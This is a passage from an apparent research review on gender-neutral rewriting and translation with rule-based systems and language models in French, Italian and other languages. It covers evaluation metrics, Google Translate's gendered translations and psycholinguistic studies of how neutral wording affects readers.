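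Claude did almost as well as the rules when the prompt gave it the right noun. It also avoided some of their grammatical errors. In a sentence about a Protestant army, the rules left two verbs in the plural, while Claude made both singular. Without the dictionary, Claude did slightly worse than no rewriting on Wikipedia. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts a suitable collective noun as an error if it differs from the one in the reference.

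Asking Claude to correct the rules' output made the text much worse. In one case, Claude changed *la rébellion cachée* ("the hidden rebellion") back to the masculine *les rebelles cachés* ("the hidden rebels"). Grammar correction can undo neutral wording in French as well as in English.

The two neural models fixed some agreement errors in their training data but introduced new ones. M2M100 changed the name of the Zemski Sobor, a Russian assembly, to "Nebski", and T5-small couldn't produce the letter *œ*.

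### When the collective noun changes the meaning

A sentence with a collective noun may be grammatical but still wrong. The annotation instructions give the example of *l'un des auteurs* ("one of the authors") becoming *l'un de l'autorat* ("one of the authorship").

Claude's own choices produced other problems. It changed a king's debt to the merchants of Lübeck into a debt to *le négoce* ("the trade"). In a sentence about a Chinese general, the rules kept "his own ships", but Claude wrote "his own fleet", although the word for ships doesn't indicate anyone's gender. Claude had apparently learned to look for plurals it could replace with collective nouns. In an automatic check, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, found 238 errors of meaning in the 500 sentences of this version of Claude's output.

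With the dictionary, Claude sometimes ignored a bad suggestion. For example, one text described candidates as "most of them representatives of the Kurdish community", and the rules changed this to say they came "from the representation" of that community. Claude kept *représentants*, which is masculine but makes sense.

The human references don't always preserve the meaning either. One original sentence is a request to inform the members of the European Parliament who are in charge of agricultural issues. The reference replaces them with *le parlement européen chargé des dossiers agricoles*, so the whole Parliament seems to be in charge of agriculture. The rules made the same replacement but left *chargés* in the plural. Word error rate counts the wrong ending as an error but not the change of meaning. Similarly, the reference for the sentence about citizens uses *citoyenneté*, which most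 French readers would understand as "citizenship".

Before discussing their labels, the two annotators agreed on only 55% of the errors of meaning in the Wikipedia sentences and 27% in the parliamentary ones. Doyen and Todirascu explain that many collective nouns are rare in everyday French, so it is hard to say when one sounds wrong. They suggest adding a step that checks whether the noun fits its context.

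### Measuring neutrality and meaning separately

GeNRe makes only one kind of change, so comparing its output with a single reference gives at least a rough measure of its accuracy. This comparison works poorly for a program that can rephrase freely, since even professional translators rarely choose the same wording.

Piergentili tested whether standard translation measures could recognise neutral text, using translations by DeepL and Amazon Translate, some gendered and others made neutral by hand. For each measure, Piergentili scored every translation against a gendered reference and a neutral one, and labelled it by whichever reference gave the better score. BLEU labelled 92% of DeepL's gendered sentences correctly but only 52% of the neutral ones, hardly better than guessing. The best measure, which counts the edits needed to reach the reference, labelled 66% of the neutral ones correctly.

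Researchers have therefore developed tools that judge the output without a reference. One is a classifier that labels Italian sentences as gendered or neutral. Training it required many neutral sentences, which are rare in Italian. Piergentili and colleagues started with about 200 sets of words such as *il vicinato* ("the neighbourhood"), *i vicini* ("the neighbours", masculine) and *le vicine* (feminine), and added variants to reach about 800. GPT-3.5 then wrote matching sentences around each set and rewrote them with more varied structures. This produced about 240,000 training sentences, but about 40% of a sample of the rewritten ones had errors in their gender forms.

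Despite this noise, the classifier labelled 90% of the DeepL sentences and 87% of the Amazon ones correctly, compared with 78% for the best reference-based measure. The classifier works only in Italian, and another language would need new training data.

A general language model can do the same job with a prompt. *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as judges. All five were more accurate when they labelled each phrase about a person before judging the whole sentence. In a Spanish sentence about citizens who might feel swindled or sacrificed, GPT-4o marked *los ciudadanos* ("the citizens") and *estafados* ("swindled") as masculine. It marked *víctimas sacrificadas* ("sacrificed victims") as neutral, because *víctima* is grammatically feminine whatever the victim's gender. It then labelled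 the whole sentence gendered.

GPT-4o (August 2024 version) labelled 90.72% of the Italian reference sentences correctly, compared with 81.37% for the classifier. GPT-4o therefore can't measure very high neutrality precisely. If it is equally accurate on neutral and gendered sentences, a perfect rewriter would score only about 91%. That score may be even lower, because the models in this test tended to label neutral sentences as gendered.

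#### Similarity of meaning

Neither tool checks whether the output means the same as the input. For this, researchers use BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. A version of the language model BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. The program then finds the most similar word in the other sentence and calculates:

precision (P) = average similarity of each output word to its best match in the input

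recall (R) = average similarity of each input word to its best match in the output

BERTScore = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Gender barely affects BERTScore. In the test with DeepL, the neutral translations averaged 84.25 out of 100 against neutral references and 84.36 against gendered ones. The metric is therefore unsuitable for measuring neutrality, but it can still measure similarity of meaning without lowering a rewriter's score for removing gender.

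Piergentili and colleagues compared the professional translators' neutral sentences with the gendered originals to find out what score to expect. The scores averaged 93.34, with a standard deviation of 5.46. They set the minimum for human-level preservation of meaning at one standard deviation below the average, or about 87.9.

This minimum is lenient because, if the human scores follow a normal distribution, about 84% of individual human rewrites score above 87.9. A high score doesn't always mean a good rewrite, since a program that returns its input unchanged gets 100. The validation shows only that BERTScore is insensitive to gender, not that it detects small but important changes, such as "pensioners" becoming "some pensioners".

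### The Italian challenge on gender-fair rewriting

*GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) presents Gender-Fair Generation, a public challenge that compares how well language models detect gendered Italian, rewrite it, and avoid it when translating from English. For rewriting, the challenge combines three datasets, two of which call for existing neutral words and one of which tests the schwa.

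GFL-it contains 2,170 short texts from administrative documents of the University of Brescia. Five paid experts found 4,311 gendered expressions in 1,215 of the texts and proposed alternatives. In 3,772 cases, the text used one gender for a mixed group, as in *gli iscritti* ("those enrolled", masculine), which an expert changed to *le persone iscritte* ("the enrolled persons"). In 597, it used one gender for a generic or unknown person. In 31, the form didn't match the person's gender, as in *il professore ordinario Maria Rossi*, which gives a woman a masculine title.

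The other dataset is the 750 parliamentary sentences mentioned above, which come from GeNTE, an English-Italian test set. Savoldi and colleagues later extended it to German, Spanish and Greek as mGeNTE, the source of the earlier examples about pensioners and the Commissioner. Each item has an English original, a gendered version and a neutral version by a professional translator. In these 750, the English doesn't reveal anyone's gender, so removing gender from the Italian loses nothing the speaker said. Each Italian sentence has an average of 2.6 gendered words to change.

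The challenge scores these rewrites with the neutrality classifier alone, so a model could get full marks for a neutral sentence about something else. This is a good reason to also measure whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning.

The challenge is part of CALAMITA, a benchmark for Italian language models. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) ran its 22 challenges on four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Piergentili and colleagues then tested eleven models, including a commercial one, on the 750 parliamentary sentences. They used the challenge's short rewriting prompt with eight examples, and GPT-4o, instead of the classifier, judged neutrality. With the Italian version of the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made 75.33% of the sentences neutral, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with 54.67% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with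 52.93%. The other eight models scored between 20.67% and 47.47%.

### Why prompted models often leave gender in

Piergentili and colleagues also translated the short prompt into English and wrote a longer one in both languages. The longer prompt lists strategies such as collective nouns, passives and relative clauses, and forbids paired forms, asterisks and the schwa. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and GPT-4.1 is the April 2025 version.

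The comparison includes Inclusively, the only earlier model made for this task. Greco and colleagues built it from IT5, the Italian model that also did well with the schwa, but they used private data, so other researchers can't repeat their tests. Inclusively can't follow prompts, so it receives only the sentence. The table shows ten of the twelve systems, omitting two middle sizes of Qwen3.

| Model | Parameters | Neutral, average of four prompts | Neutral, best prompt | BERTScore, average |
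|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 7 billion | 21.80% | 22.80% | 88.32 |
| LLaMAntino | 8 billion | 38.07% | 46.53% | 89.09 |
| Velvet | 14 billion | 30.97% | 34.27% | 89.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 29.93% | 32.40% | 90.95 |
| Phi 4 | 14 billion | 48.03% | 50.27% | 91.20 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 53.37% | 57.20% | 89.17 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 23.40% | 25.60% | 96.97 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 48.80% | 54.67% | 92.80 |
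| GPT-4.1 | not public | 78.37% | 89.07% | 94.83 |
| Inclusively | 0.78 billion | 38.80% | – | 96.39 |

Most models failed by leaving gendered words in the sentence. The small Qwen3 model had the highest BERTScore because it changed very little. Minerva, LLaMAntino and Velvet, which were built or adapted for Italian, changed more of each sentence but still neutralised fewer than two in five sentences on average. Proficiency in Italian evidently isn't enough to make a model avoid gendered words, perhaps because ordinary Italian text contains so few examples of neutral wording.

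GPT-4.1 is the only model that did well on both measures. With its best prompt, its BERTScore was 93.21, almost the same as the professional translators' average of 93.34. Its score of 89.07% from the judge is also close to the highest that the judge's accuracy allows. But the judge and the rewriter are both OpenAI models and may miss the same gendered words, so human evaluation would be more convincing.

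The choice of prompt had a large effect, which varied between models. GPT-4.1 reached 89.07% with the short English prompt but only 73.73% to 75.33% with the other three. LLaMAntino rose from about 30% with the short prompts to about 46% with the long ones. A list of strategies can help a weaker model but doesn't reliably improve a strong one. Anyone using a model for this task would benefit from testing several prompts on their own texts.

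Newer models may well do better than GPT-4.1. Piergentili's 2026 thesis reports the same rewriting scores and adds tests of how well programs find gendered sentences, but includes no newer rewriting models.

### Training smaller models

Some organisations can't send their documents to a commercial model. Piergentili and colleagues worked with an Italian e-learning company that preferred to process sensitive texts on its own computers, so they trained six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to see whether these could match larger ones.

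No large public collection of human-written Italian pairs existed, so they reused a cleaned version of the sentences GPT-3.5 had written for the classifier, which gave 162,778 pairs of a gendered and a neutral sentence. Because GPT-3.5 wrote freely, the two sentences in a pair sometimes differed in more than gender. The researchers therefore made a second training set from the more similar half by BERTScore, 81,389 pairs that scored at least 94.43. The average BERTScore was 90.44 in the full set and 96.97 in the filtered one.

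They trained each model on both sets with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small number of added parameters. This needs much less memory than training the whole model.

With the full set, all six models produced more neutral sentences than Inclusively. Four of them also beat the best result of the prompted Llama 3.3, which is five to nine times as large. But their BERTScores fell below the human-level minimum because they invented content. This is worse than leaving a masculine word in place, because an editor can see a leftover *senatori* at once but has to compare the two texts to notice an invented detail.

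With the filtered set, the models preserved meaning as well as humans did, but neutrality improved much less. For LLaMAntino and Phi 4, neutrality was lower than with prompts alone.

The filter probably removed many of the most useful examples. A pair's BERTScore is highest when the neutral sentence differs by only a word or two, such as when a collective noun replaces a plural. Pairs with a new verb or a different sentence structure score lower, even when they are correct. The translators' rewrites averaged 93.34, below the filter's minimum of 94.43. The two collections contain different sentences, but the comparison suggests the filter was too strict. A better filter would remove pairs with invented content and keep heavily rephrased ones, which BERTScore alone can't do.

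#### A check with another measure

Piergentili and colleagues suspected that the models trained on the filtered set had learned to please BERTScore rather than to preserve meaning. To test this, they scored the same outputs with BARTScore, which measures similarity in another way. It uses the language model BART to estimate how probable the output is, given the input:

BARTScore = Σ weight(i) × ln p(output word i | input, earlier output words)

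If both measures capture meaning, they should mostly agree. The researchers compared them using two kinds of correlation. Pearson's shows how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's shows how closely they rank the outputs in the same order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Training set | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.814 | 0.907 |
| Filtered | 0.914 | 0.679 |

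For the models trained on the filtered set, the linear correlation between the scores is higher, but the rank correlation is much lower. The researchers conclude that these models had partly learned to reproduce features that raise BERTScore.

The lower Spearman value has a simpler explanation. Most outputs of these models are nearly identical to the input, so their scores are close together and tiny differences can change their ranking. A few outputs that score low on both measures can still keep the Pearson value high. The version of BART in this test was also trained mainly on English text, which makes its scores for Italian less reliable. The drop in neutrality is stronger evidence against the filter than these correlations.

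### Finding the sentences that need rewriting

All 750 test sentences need changes, but most documents also contain sentences that are already neutral or don't mention people, so a writing tool has to identify which sentences to rewrite. Piergentili tested this on the 750 gendered sentences, their 750 neutral versions and 400 sentences that don't mention people, such as *Occorre rivedere la questione* ("The issue needs to be reviewed").

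The table gives the share of correct labels for the classifier and for Qwen3 32B, the best language model in this test. Qwen3 received an Italian prompt with either two labels (gendered and neutral) or three, the third being for sentences that don't mention people. The figures count the third label as neutral, since neither kind of sentence needs rewriting.

| Sentences | Classifier | Qwen3 32B, two labels | Qwen3 32B, three labels |
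|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered | 76.7% | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| Neutral | 89.5% | 78.9% | 77.5% |
| No people | 95.0% | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| All | 85.6% | 81.3% | 83.0% |

The classifier has only 0.11 billion parameters, about one three-hundredth as many as Qwen3 32B, but is more accurate overall. It would be a sensible choice for a company with limited computing power. The models trained to rewrite were only 60% to 65% accurate at this task because they labelled most sentences neutral.

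If a tool used the classifier to select sentences and GPT-4.1 with its best prompt to rewrite them, it would make about 68% of the gendered sentences neutral (0.767 × 0.891), assuming the errors in the two steps are unrelated. With the prompted Llama 3.3, which a company could run itself, this would fall to about 44%. The classifier would also flag about one in ten sentences that are already neutral. The rewriting tests don't include such sentences, so they don't show how often a model would change them unnecessarily.

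## Neutral translation from English into gendered languages

Translating from English into a language like Italian often adds gender that the English sentence doesn't state. "The doctors are glad" can refer to men, women or both. The usual Italian translation, *i medici sono contenti*, is masculine, and *le dottoresse sono contente* refers only to women. A neutral translation needs other words, such as *il personale medico è contento* ("the medical staff is glad"), where *contento* agrees with *personale* ("staff") and doesn't indicate the doctors' gender. Ordinary translation systems almost never produce such wording. Language models produce it much more often when prompted to, but not reliably.

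*Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations* (2020) points out that a system reveals its gender preference when it has to return a single translation of an ambiguous sentence. Studies from 2026 still find a preference for the masculine. Rescigno and colleagues tested two models on English references to people of unclear gender, and both translated far more of them as masculine than as feminine. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports the same preference in every system it tested on translating job titles from Basque into languages with grammatical gender.

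### Three places to act

Developers can deal with the missing gender after, alongside or during translation.

A rewriter can change a machine translation system's output, as Alhafni and colleagues' program does for Arabic. But a rewriter given only the translation can't determine whether the original specified a gender. For example, "Even the founder herself abandoned the project" needs the feminine *fondatrice* in Italian, and a rewriter without the English sentence might remove it.

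A service can also show several translations, if there is a user to choose between them.

The third option is to produce a neutral translation directly. Ordinary translation systems learn from existing translations, which rarely contain neutral wording. Piergentili explains why two common ways of controlling such systems don't help much. Developers can force a system to use certain words, but they would have to know the neutral wording in advance, and it varies from sentence to sentence. They can also generate several translations and pick the most neutral, but this only works if at least one of them is neutral. With a language model, developers can instead give an instruction to translate neutrally.

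### How Google Translate came to use rewriting

In December 2018 Google Translate began to show both feminine and masculine translations when translating single English words into four languages and Turkish sentences into English. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes three steps for the Turkish sentences. First, a classifier checks whether the sentence leaves gender open. A list of pronouns isn't enough, because *Biliyor mu?* ("Does he know?" or "Does she know?") contains no pronoun. The translation model then produces a feminine and a masculine version, each requested by a marker at the start of the Turkish sentence. Finally, the program compares the two versions and shows both only if gender is the only difference. If one contains "really" and the other "actually", the user sees a single default translation.

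Because the model generated the two versions independently, they often differed in more than gender. The system showed both versions for only about 60% of eligible sentences.

*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes the rewriting method that replaced this one in 2020. The system translated the sentence once and checked whether a neutral phrase had become gendered. If so, a small neural network rewrote the translation in the other gender, and a final check confirmed that nothing else had changed. To create the training data, a program swapped masculine and feminine pronouns in English text, and a language model chose between candidates such as "him" and "his" for "her", much as in Sun and colleagues' rewriter. The network produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

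Google measured the improvement by how often a translation chose a gender that the source didn't state:

bias reduction = (old rate − new rate) / old rate

A fall from 90% to 45% is therefore a 50% reduction. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% with the old method to 95% with the new one. The reduction was at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. When the system showed both versions, this was the correct choice 97% of the time.

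All four languages were translated into English, where a rewriter mostly has to change pronouns. Google launched translations from English into Spanish at the same time, but used the older three-step approach for them. A Spanish rewriter would also have had to change nouns, articles and adjectives.

The feature is still limited. According to Google's *Get gendered translations*, users can get feminine and masculine translations of single words in several languages, but fewer languages support short phrases and sentences. Google's help pages also say that gender-specific translations don't yet work with every option, and that saving one saves "both feminine and masculine results". Users thus choose between two genders, although Johnson wrote in 2018 that Google planned to address non-binary gender too.

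For unsupported languages and sentence types, users get whichever gender the system picks. Slator, a translation trade publication, quotes Vanmassenhove's examples from an early stage of Google's work on the problem. Google translated "I am beautiful" into Spanish as masculine but "I am a beautiful surgeon" as feminine.

### When a neutral translation is right

*Gender Neutralization for an Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, Fucci and colleagues, 2023) defined neutral translation for English and Italian by reviewing institutional guidelines. Piergentili's thesis sets out three conditions: a translation should not express gender if the source gives no basis for it, should express gender if the source does, and should not carry over an English generic masculine. The table shows how these conditions apply.

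| English | Italian | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles may only proceed at walking pace | *a passo di persona*, "at a person's pace", instead of the usual *a passo d'uomo*, "at a man's pace" | The English states no gender |
| Even the founder herself abandoned the project | *la fondatrice*, feminine | "Herself" shows that the founder is a woman |
| Earth was pristine before men appeared | *esseri umani*, "human beings" | "Men" means everyone |
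| It affects one to two percent of the population, more commonly men | *uomini*, "men" | "Men" means male people |

Names don't count as evidence of gender. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italian and a woman's in German. Piergentili recommends neutral wording when a translator can't tell whether a masculine word is generic. The translation must also be fluent and faithful to the source.

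Piergentili makes an exception for people who describe themselves. "When I was a freshman in college" becomes masculine in Italian, on the assumption that speakers choose words that fit their own identity. This assumption is weak for "freshman", which many women use for themselves, so a neutral translation would be safer.

The evidence of a person's gender may also be in another sentence. Suppose a text mentions a conversation with a young man and continues, "Only later I realized that this person was a professor". Only the first sentence shows that the professor is a man, so a system that translates one sentence at a time would have no reason to use the masculine in the second.

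### English to Italian with GPT-4

*A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) compared Amazon Translate, DeepL and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The test sentences came from the 750 in GeNTE whose English doesn't reveal anyone's gender. Three of the researchers, all native speakers of Italian, rated the same 200 translations from each system and prompt.

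When not asked for neutral wording, all three systems used only gendered expressions for people, mostly masculine, in about 97% of their translations. The few neutral translations were accidental. For example, a system might translate "we have addressed" as *abbiamo affrontato*, which doesn't show gender, where the human reference has the masculine *ci siamo occupati*.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 prompts with three example translations. In one example, "of the writers" becomes *di chi scrive* ("of those who write") instead of the masculine *degli scrittori*. They tried three formats:

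- The English sentence, a gendered translation and a neutral one, with no explanation.
- An explanation that finds the problem phrases in the English and chooses neutral Italian for each.
- An explanation that first gives a gendered Italian translation and then replaces the gendered words.

With these prompts, about 65% to 70% of the translations were fully neutral and another 15% were partly neutral. The format that works from the English alone did slightly worse than the other two. The researchers suspect that having a gendered translation to compare with helps. In the last format, the model in effect translates and then rewrites within a single answer.

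GPT-4 produced about as many neutral translations when the examples contained none of the gendered terms in the test, so it wasn't just copying replacements from the examples. The wording of these translations was slightly less acceptable.

#### Are the neutral translations any good?

The raters also judged whether each neutral expression was fluent and kept the meaning, on a four-point scale from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". In the best set-ups, they found just over 60% of the neutralised translations fully acceptable. Since they rated only outputs with some neutral wording, which were 80% to 85% of the total, roughly half of all sentences had an acceptable neutral expression. Some of those sentences still contained a gendered word elsewhere.

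*L'autorità giudiziaria* ("the judicial authority") was an acceptable translation of "the judges". Translating "three actors in this field" as "three people" was unacceptable because it lost the sense of playing a role. GPT-4 translated "the rapporteur" as "who wrote the report", which is slightly inaccurate because a rapporteur is responsible for presenting a report but may not have written it.

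The raters agreed much more about neutrality than about quality. For neutrality, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It came to 0.89, and all the disagreements were oversights. For acceptability they used the intraclass correlation, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. It equals 1 if the raters agree completely, and here it was only 0.48.

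In one disputed sentence, GPT-4 translated "journalists and human rights activists" as "people who work in journalism and people active in the defence of human rights". Two raters disliked the repetition of "people" but disagreed on whether the result was still somewhat acceptable. The third called it unacceptable, partly because not everyone who works in journalism is a journalist. All three knew neutral Italian well, so unfamiliarity with it doesn't explain their disagreement.

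GPT-4 was also a slightly worse translator overall, with a BLEU score of 25.08 on a general test, compared with 31.04 for Amazon and 30.75 for DeepL. All three systems have changed since that test, so these scores don't describe their performance in late 2026.

### Spanish, German, Italian and Greek

Every sentence in the GPT-4 test needed a neutral translation, so a model that removed gender everywhere would have done well. In 2025, Savoldi and colleagues used mGeNTE to test whether models also keep gender when the source sentence states it. Half of its 1,500 sentences per language don't specify gender, and the other half state it with words such as "Mr" or "her", split equally between men and women.

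The study used five open-weight models, chosen for translating well and following the required format: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 4 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. For each sentence, a model first had to label the English as "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly. This tests separately whether a model can identify when a neutral translation is appropriate and whether it can write one.

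Every prompt contained the rules and four examples. Some also included guidelines for neutral wording, a system prompt that described the model as a specialist in neutral language, or both. Five models were tested with four prompts in four languages, for a total of 80 combinations. GPT-4o labelled the translations as neutral or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 92% of a sample of 1,000.

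The table compares the languages. Translation quality is the average score on xCOMET, an automatic measure with a maximum of 1. The label score is an F1 score averaged over the two labels, shown as a range from the worst model to the best. The last column gives the number of gendered words in the human translations of the 750 ambiguous sentences.

| Language | Translation quality | Label score | Neutral translation | Gendered words |
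|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.96 | 0.87–0.94 | better | 1,331 |
| Spanish | 0.95 | 0.88–0.94 | better | 1,974 |
| Italian | 0.95 | 0.88–0.94 | worse | 2,141 |
| Greek | 0.83 | 0.83–0.93 | worse | 1,691 |

The models labelled most sentences correctly in every language, and they nearly always used gendered wording where the English required it. But in many combinations of model and language, they gave a neutral translation for fewer than half of the sentences they had labelled "neutral". Only Qwen 2.5 in Spanish and German, and Phi 4 in German, followed their "neutral" labels more consistently.

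A translation service could still use the label by sending every sentence marked "neutral" to a separate rewriter, along with the English source. These models label sentences well, and GPT-4.1 later rewrote sentences well in Italian, but the study didn't test the two steps together.

Larger models generally wrote more neutral translations, and Qwen 2.5 did best overall. Phi 4 came second in German and Greek, ahead of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. All the models did best with both the guidelines and the system prompt, and worst with neither. Without them, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models.

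Greek probably did worse because the models translate into it less well. That can't explain the Italian result, because translation quality was as high in Italian as in Spanish. The researchers suggest that German may benefit from the greater use of inclusive language in German texts. German may also be easier because it has the fewest words to neutralise, and a translation counted as neutral only if every reference to a person was neutral. But the number of words to neutralise doesn't explain why Spanish did better than Greek.

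### What the models rely on

To find out why recognising and writing differ so much, Savoldi and colleagues measured which parts of the prompt influenced Qwen 2.5. A model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, e. The researchers calculated how strongly each piece i affected the scores that the model gave to the words in its output:

relevance(i) = | e(i) · gradient of the summed output scores with respect to e(i) |

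The gradient measures how much the scores would change if the numbers for that piece changed slightly. The researchers then counted how often each part of the prompt was among the ten most relevant pieces. They analysed about 4,000 correct labels and, for each language, 400 to 600 translations that people had checked by hand.

When choosing the label, the model relied mainly on the rules at the start of the prompt. It relied little on the English sentence, though somewhat more when the sentence contained a word like "he" or "her". The researchers conclude that the model checks for such words and defaults to neutral if it finds none. However, the method scores only words that are present, so it could not easily show that a model had used the absence of "he".

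This explanation makes the high label scores less impressive. The researchers selected many of the gendered sentences by searching for titles and pronouns, so a simple word search might also do well on this test. A word search would fail on a sentence like "Earth was pristine before men appeared", where "men" refers to all people.

The translation depended most on the guidelines, the rules and the neutral translations in the examples. The model's own "neutral" label had about the same influence whether the translation turned out neutral or gendered, so writing the right label doesn't seem to steer the model towards neutral wording. This fits the prompt results, where adding guidelines led to more neutral translations. Better examples in the target language may help more than better recognition, though the analysis covers only one model.

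### From genderless languages into English

Neutral wording is much easier when translating into English because English has singular "they". A Finnish sentence with *hän*, which means both "he" and "she", can become an English sentence with "they" without rephrasing. Translation systems still often choose "he" or "she".

Zahraei and Emami included sentences whose context identifies the person, such as an Indonesian one that means "Isabella loves sports and Ali loves music; she wants to be a professional athlete". The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the right pronoun in 89% of these, and Google Translate in 55%. In sentences that leave the person's gender open, both were almost always wrong.

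The expected answer there was "one". For example, the translation of a Finnish text about a Muslim king and a Christian queen should end with "One is helpful and kind", because "they" would seem to mean both people. But in most English texts about a single person, "one" would sound odd and "they" is the natural choice.

Zahraei and Emami also trained mBART-50, an open translation model, on 5,430 examples made from 1,810 sentences. It then got 87.6% of the test right, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4. It also did well in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which weren't in the new training data, but its general translation quality fell slightly.

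A translation service may not need to retrain its model to produce gender-neutral translations into English. In a test by Rarrick and colleagues, Sun and colleagues' rewriting rules produced the correct version with "they" for nearly all translations in which only pronouns marked gender. Google could offer this version next to the feminine and masculine ones, since its system already checks for gender that the source didn't state.

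## Effects on readers and models, and acceptance in practice

Removing gender from a text doesn't stop readers from assuming one. In German and French experiments, neutral wording brought women to mind more readily than the generic masculine did, but forms that show the feminine ending had a stronger effect. Training language models on neutral text has improved some measures of stereotyping and worsened others. Three professionals at an Italian company, asked about a rewriting tool, wanted it to suggest changes and leave the decision to the writer.

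### Who comes to mind in German

In a German experiment from 2001, 90 people named celebrities in what they thought was a test of their media knowledge, and the researchers counted the women. Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in twelve labs with 2,697 people (*Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*). Each participant named up to three people in each of six categories, such as politicians, singers and athletes. The instructions used one of five wordings, chosen at random. The table compares four of them with the generic masculine (*Politiker* for "politicians").

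| Wording | Women named, compared with the generic masculine |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording | +19% |
| Full pair (*Politikerinnen und Politiker*) | +41% |
| Gender star (*Politiker\*innen*) | +56% |
| Capital I (*PolitikerInnen*) | +104% |

In the four categories of the original experiment, participants could name at most 12 women. They named about 2.5 with the generic masculine, 3.6 with the full pair and 5.5 with the capital I. The generic masculine differed from the other two forms together by 0.84 standard deviations, a large effect. The 2001 study had found 0.59, but it had so few participants that the true value could have been anywhere between 0.14 and 1.04.

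Participants were randomly assigned a wording, so the real number of female politicians or athletes can't explain these differences, but it helps explain why neutral wording had so little effect. Participants thought men were more present than women in every category except singers, so they would probably name more men whatever the grammar. Their political views and their opinion of gender-inclusive language made no large difference.

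The capital I may lead people to name disproportionately many women. Participants considered male and female singers about equally present, but with this form, female participants named an average of 2.3 women out of three singers, and male participants named 1.8. *SängerInnen* differs from the feminine *Sängerinnen* ("female singers") only in its capital I, so some participants may have read it as a request for women. The gender star is also meant to include non-binary people, but the study counted only women, so it can't show whether the star does this.

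### French sentences about women and men

In 2023, Tibblin and colleagues tested French readers with a design that *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* later borrowed for language models. The 153 native speakers read a sentence such as "The neighbours were walking through the station". The next sentence mentioned "several of the women" or "several of the men", and they decided as quickly as possible whether it was a possible continuation. Readers who picture only men should reject the sentence about women. The nouns had no strong gender stereotype. The published odds imply these acceptance rates for a typical participant:

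| Wording of "the neighbours" | "Men" accepted | "Women" accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine (*les voisins*) | 96% | 78% |
| Neutral (such as *le voisinage*) | 96% | 91% |
| Full pair (*les voisines et voisins*) | 97% | 98% |
| Raised dot (*les voisin·es*) | 89% | 97% |

Neutral forms removed most of the gap between men and women, and full pairs removed all of it. The raised dot produced a small gap in the other direction. Readers may mistake *voisin·es* for the feminine *voisines*, or associate the dot with feminism and so think of women first.

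Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, used sentences about one person. In *L'élève commençait à réviser* ("The student began to study"), neither the noun nor the shortened article shows gender. The next sentence began with *il* ("he") or *elle* ("she"), and participants again judged whether it made sense. In a second experiment, some participants saw *Un·e élève* ("a student", with both articles combined) instead. The table gives the average time in milliseconds for a positive answer.

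| Experiment | Wording | Next sentence with "he" | Next sentence with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 47 students | *L'élève* | 1,468 | 1,594 |
| Second, 34 students | *L'élève* | 1,394 | 1,575 |
| Second, 36 students | *Un·e élève* | 1,446 | 1,467 |

"She" slowed readers by 126 milliseconds after the neutral noun in the first experiment and by 181 in the second. The delay almost disappeared after *un·e*. Readers also made more mistakes with "she" after the neutral noun, but *un·e* had no clear effect on mistakes.

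Neither experiment included the generic masculine, so they can't show how much of its bias a neutral noun removes, though Tibblin and colleagues' results suggest it removes a good deal. Nearly all the participants in Spinelli and colleagues' study were female psychology students, who may be less prone to a male bias than the general public.

One explanation is that French speakers usually encounter these nouns with a masculine article, as in *un enfant* ("a child"), and carry the masculine over to the neutral form. Another is that neutral words often refer to men in practice. Spinelli and colleagues quote the English sentence "We cannot tolerate attacks on the wife of an American citizen", in which the citizen is evidently a man.

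If grammar is part of the cause, a rewriter's choice of neutral noun matters. In an earlier French experiment, participants asked to imagine a member of a profession described more women when the instructions used the feminine *personne* ("person") than when they used the masculine *individu* ("individual"). Both nouns can refer to anyone, so a French rewriter could prefer *personne* without changing the meaning.

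Not every study finds that paired forms work better. In another French study from 2023, participants estimated the share of women in various groups, and their average estimates were between 49.1% and 50.0% for every gender-fair form, neutral or paired. Spinelli and colleagues think this method may miss small differences because the answers were already close to the reasonable maximum.

### Singular they and "he or she"

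Singular "they" has also had partial success in English experiments. *Beyond She and He*, a 2025 framework for research on neutral pronouns, concludes that both "he or she" and neutral pronouns such as singular "they" reduce the male bias of generic "he". But Spinelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants read short summaries about a job candidate and judged whether the candidate seemed more masculine or more feminine. Summaries with "he/she" led to more balanced judgments than those with "the applicant" or "they", and a Swedish version had the same result.

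Readers tend to assume a character is a man even when a text contains no pronouns. In two older experiments in English, about 75% of participants labelled a character male when the story gave a gender-neutral name and no other clue. Lindqvist, Akbas and colleagues also found a male bias in Finnish and Turkish, whose pronouns don't mark gender. The country's level of gender equality made no difference.

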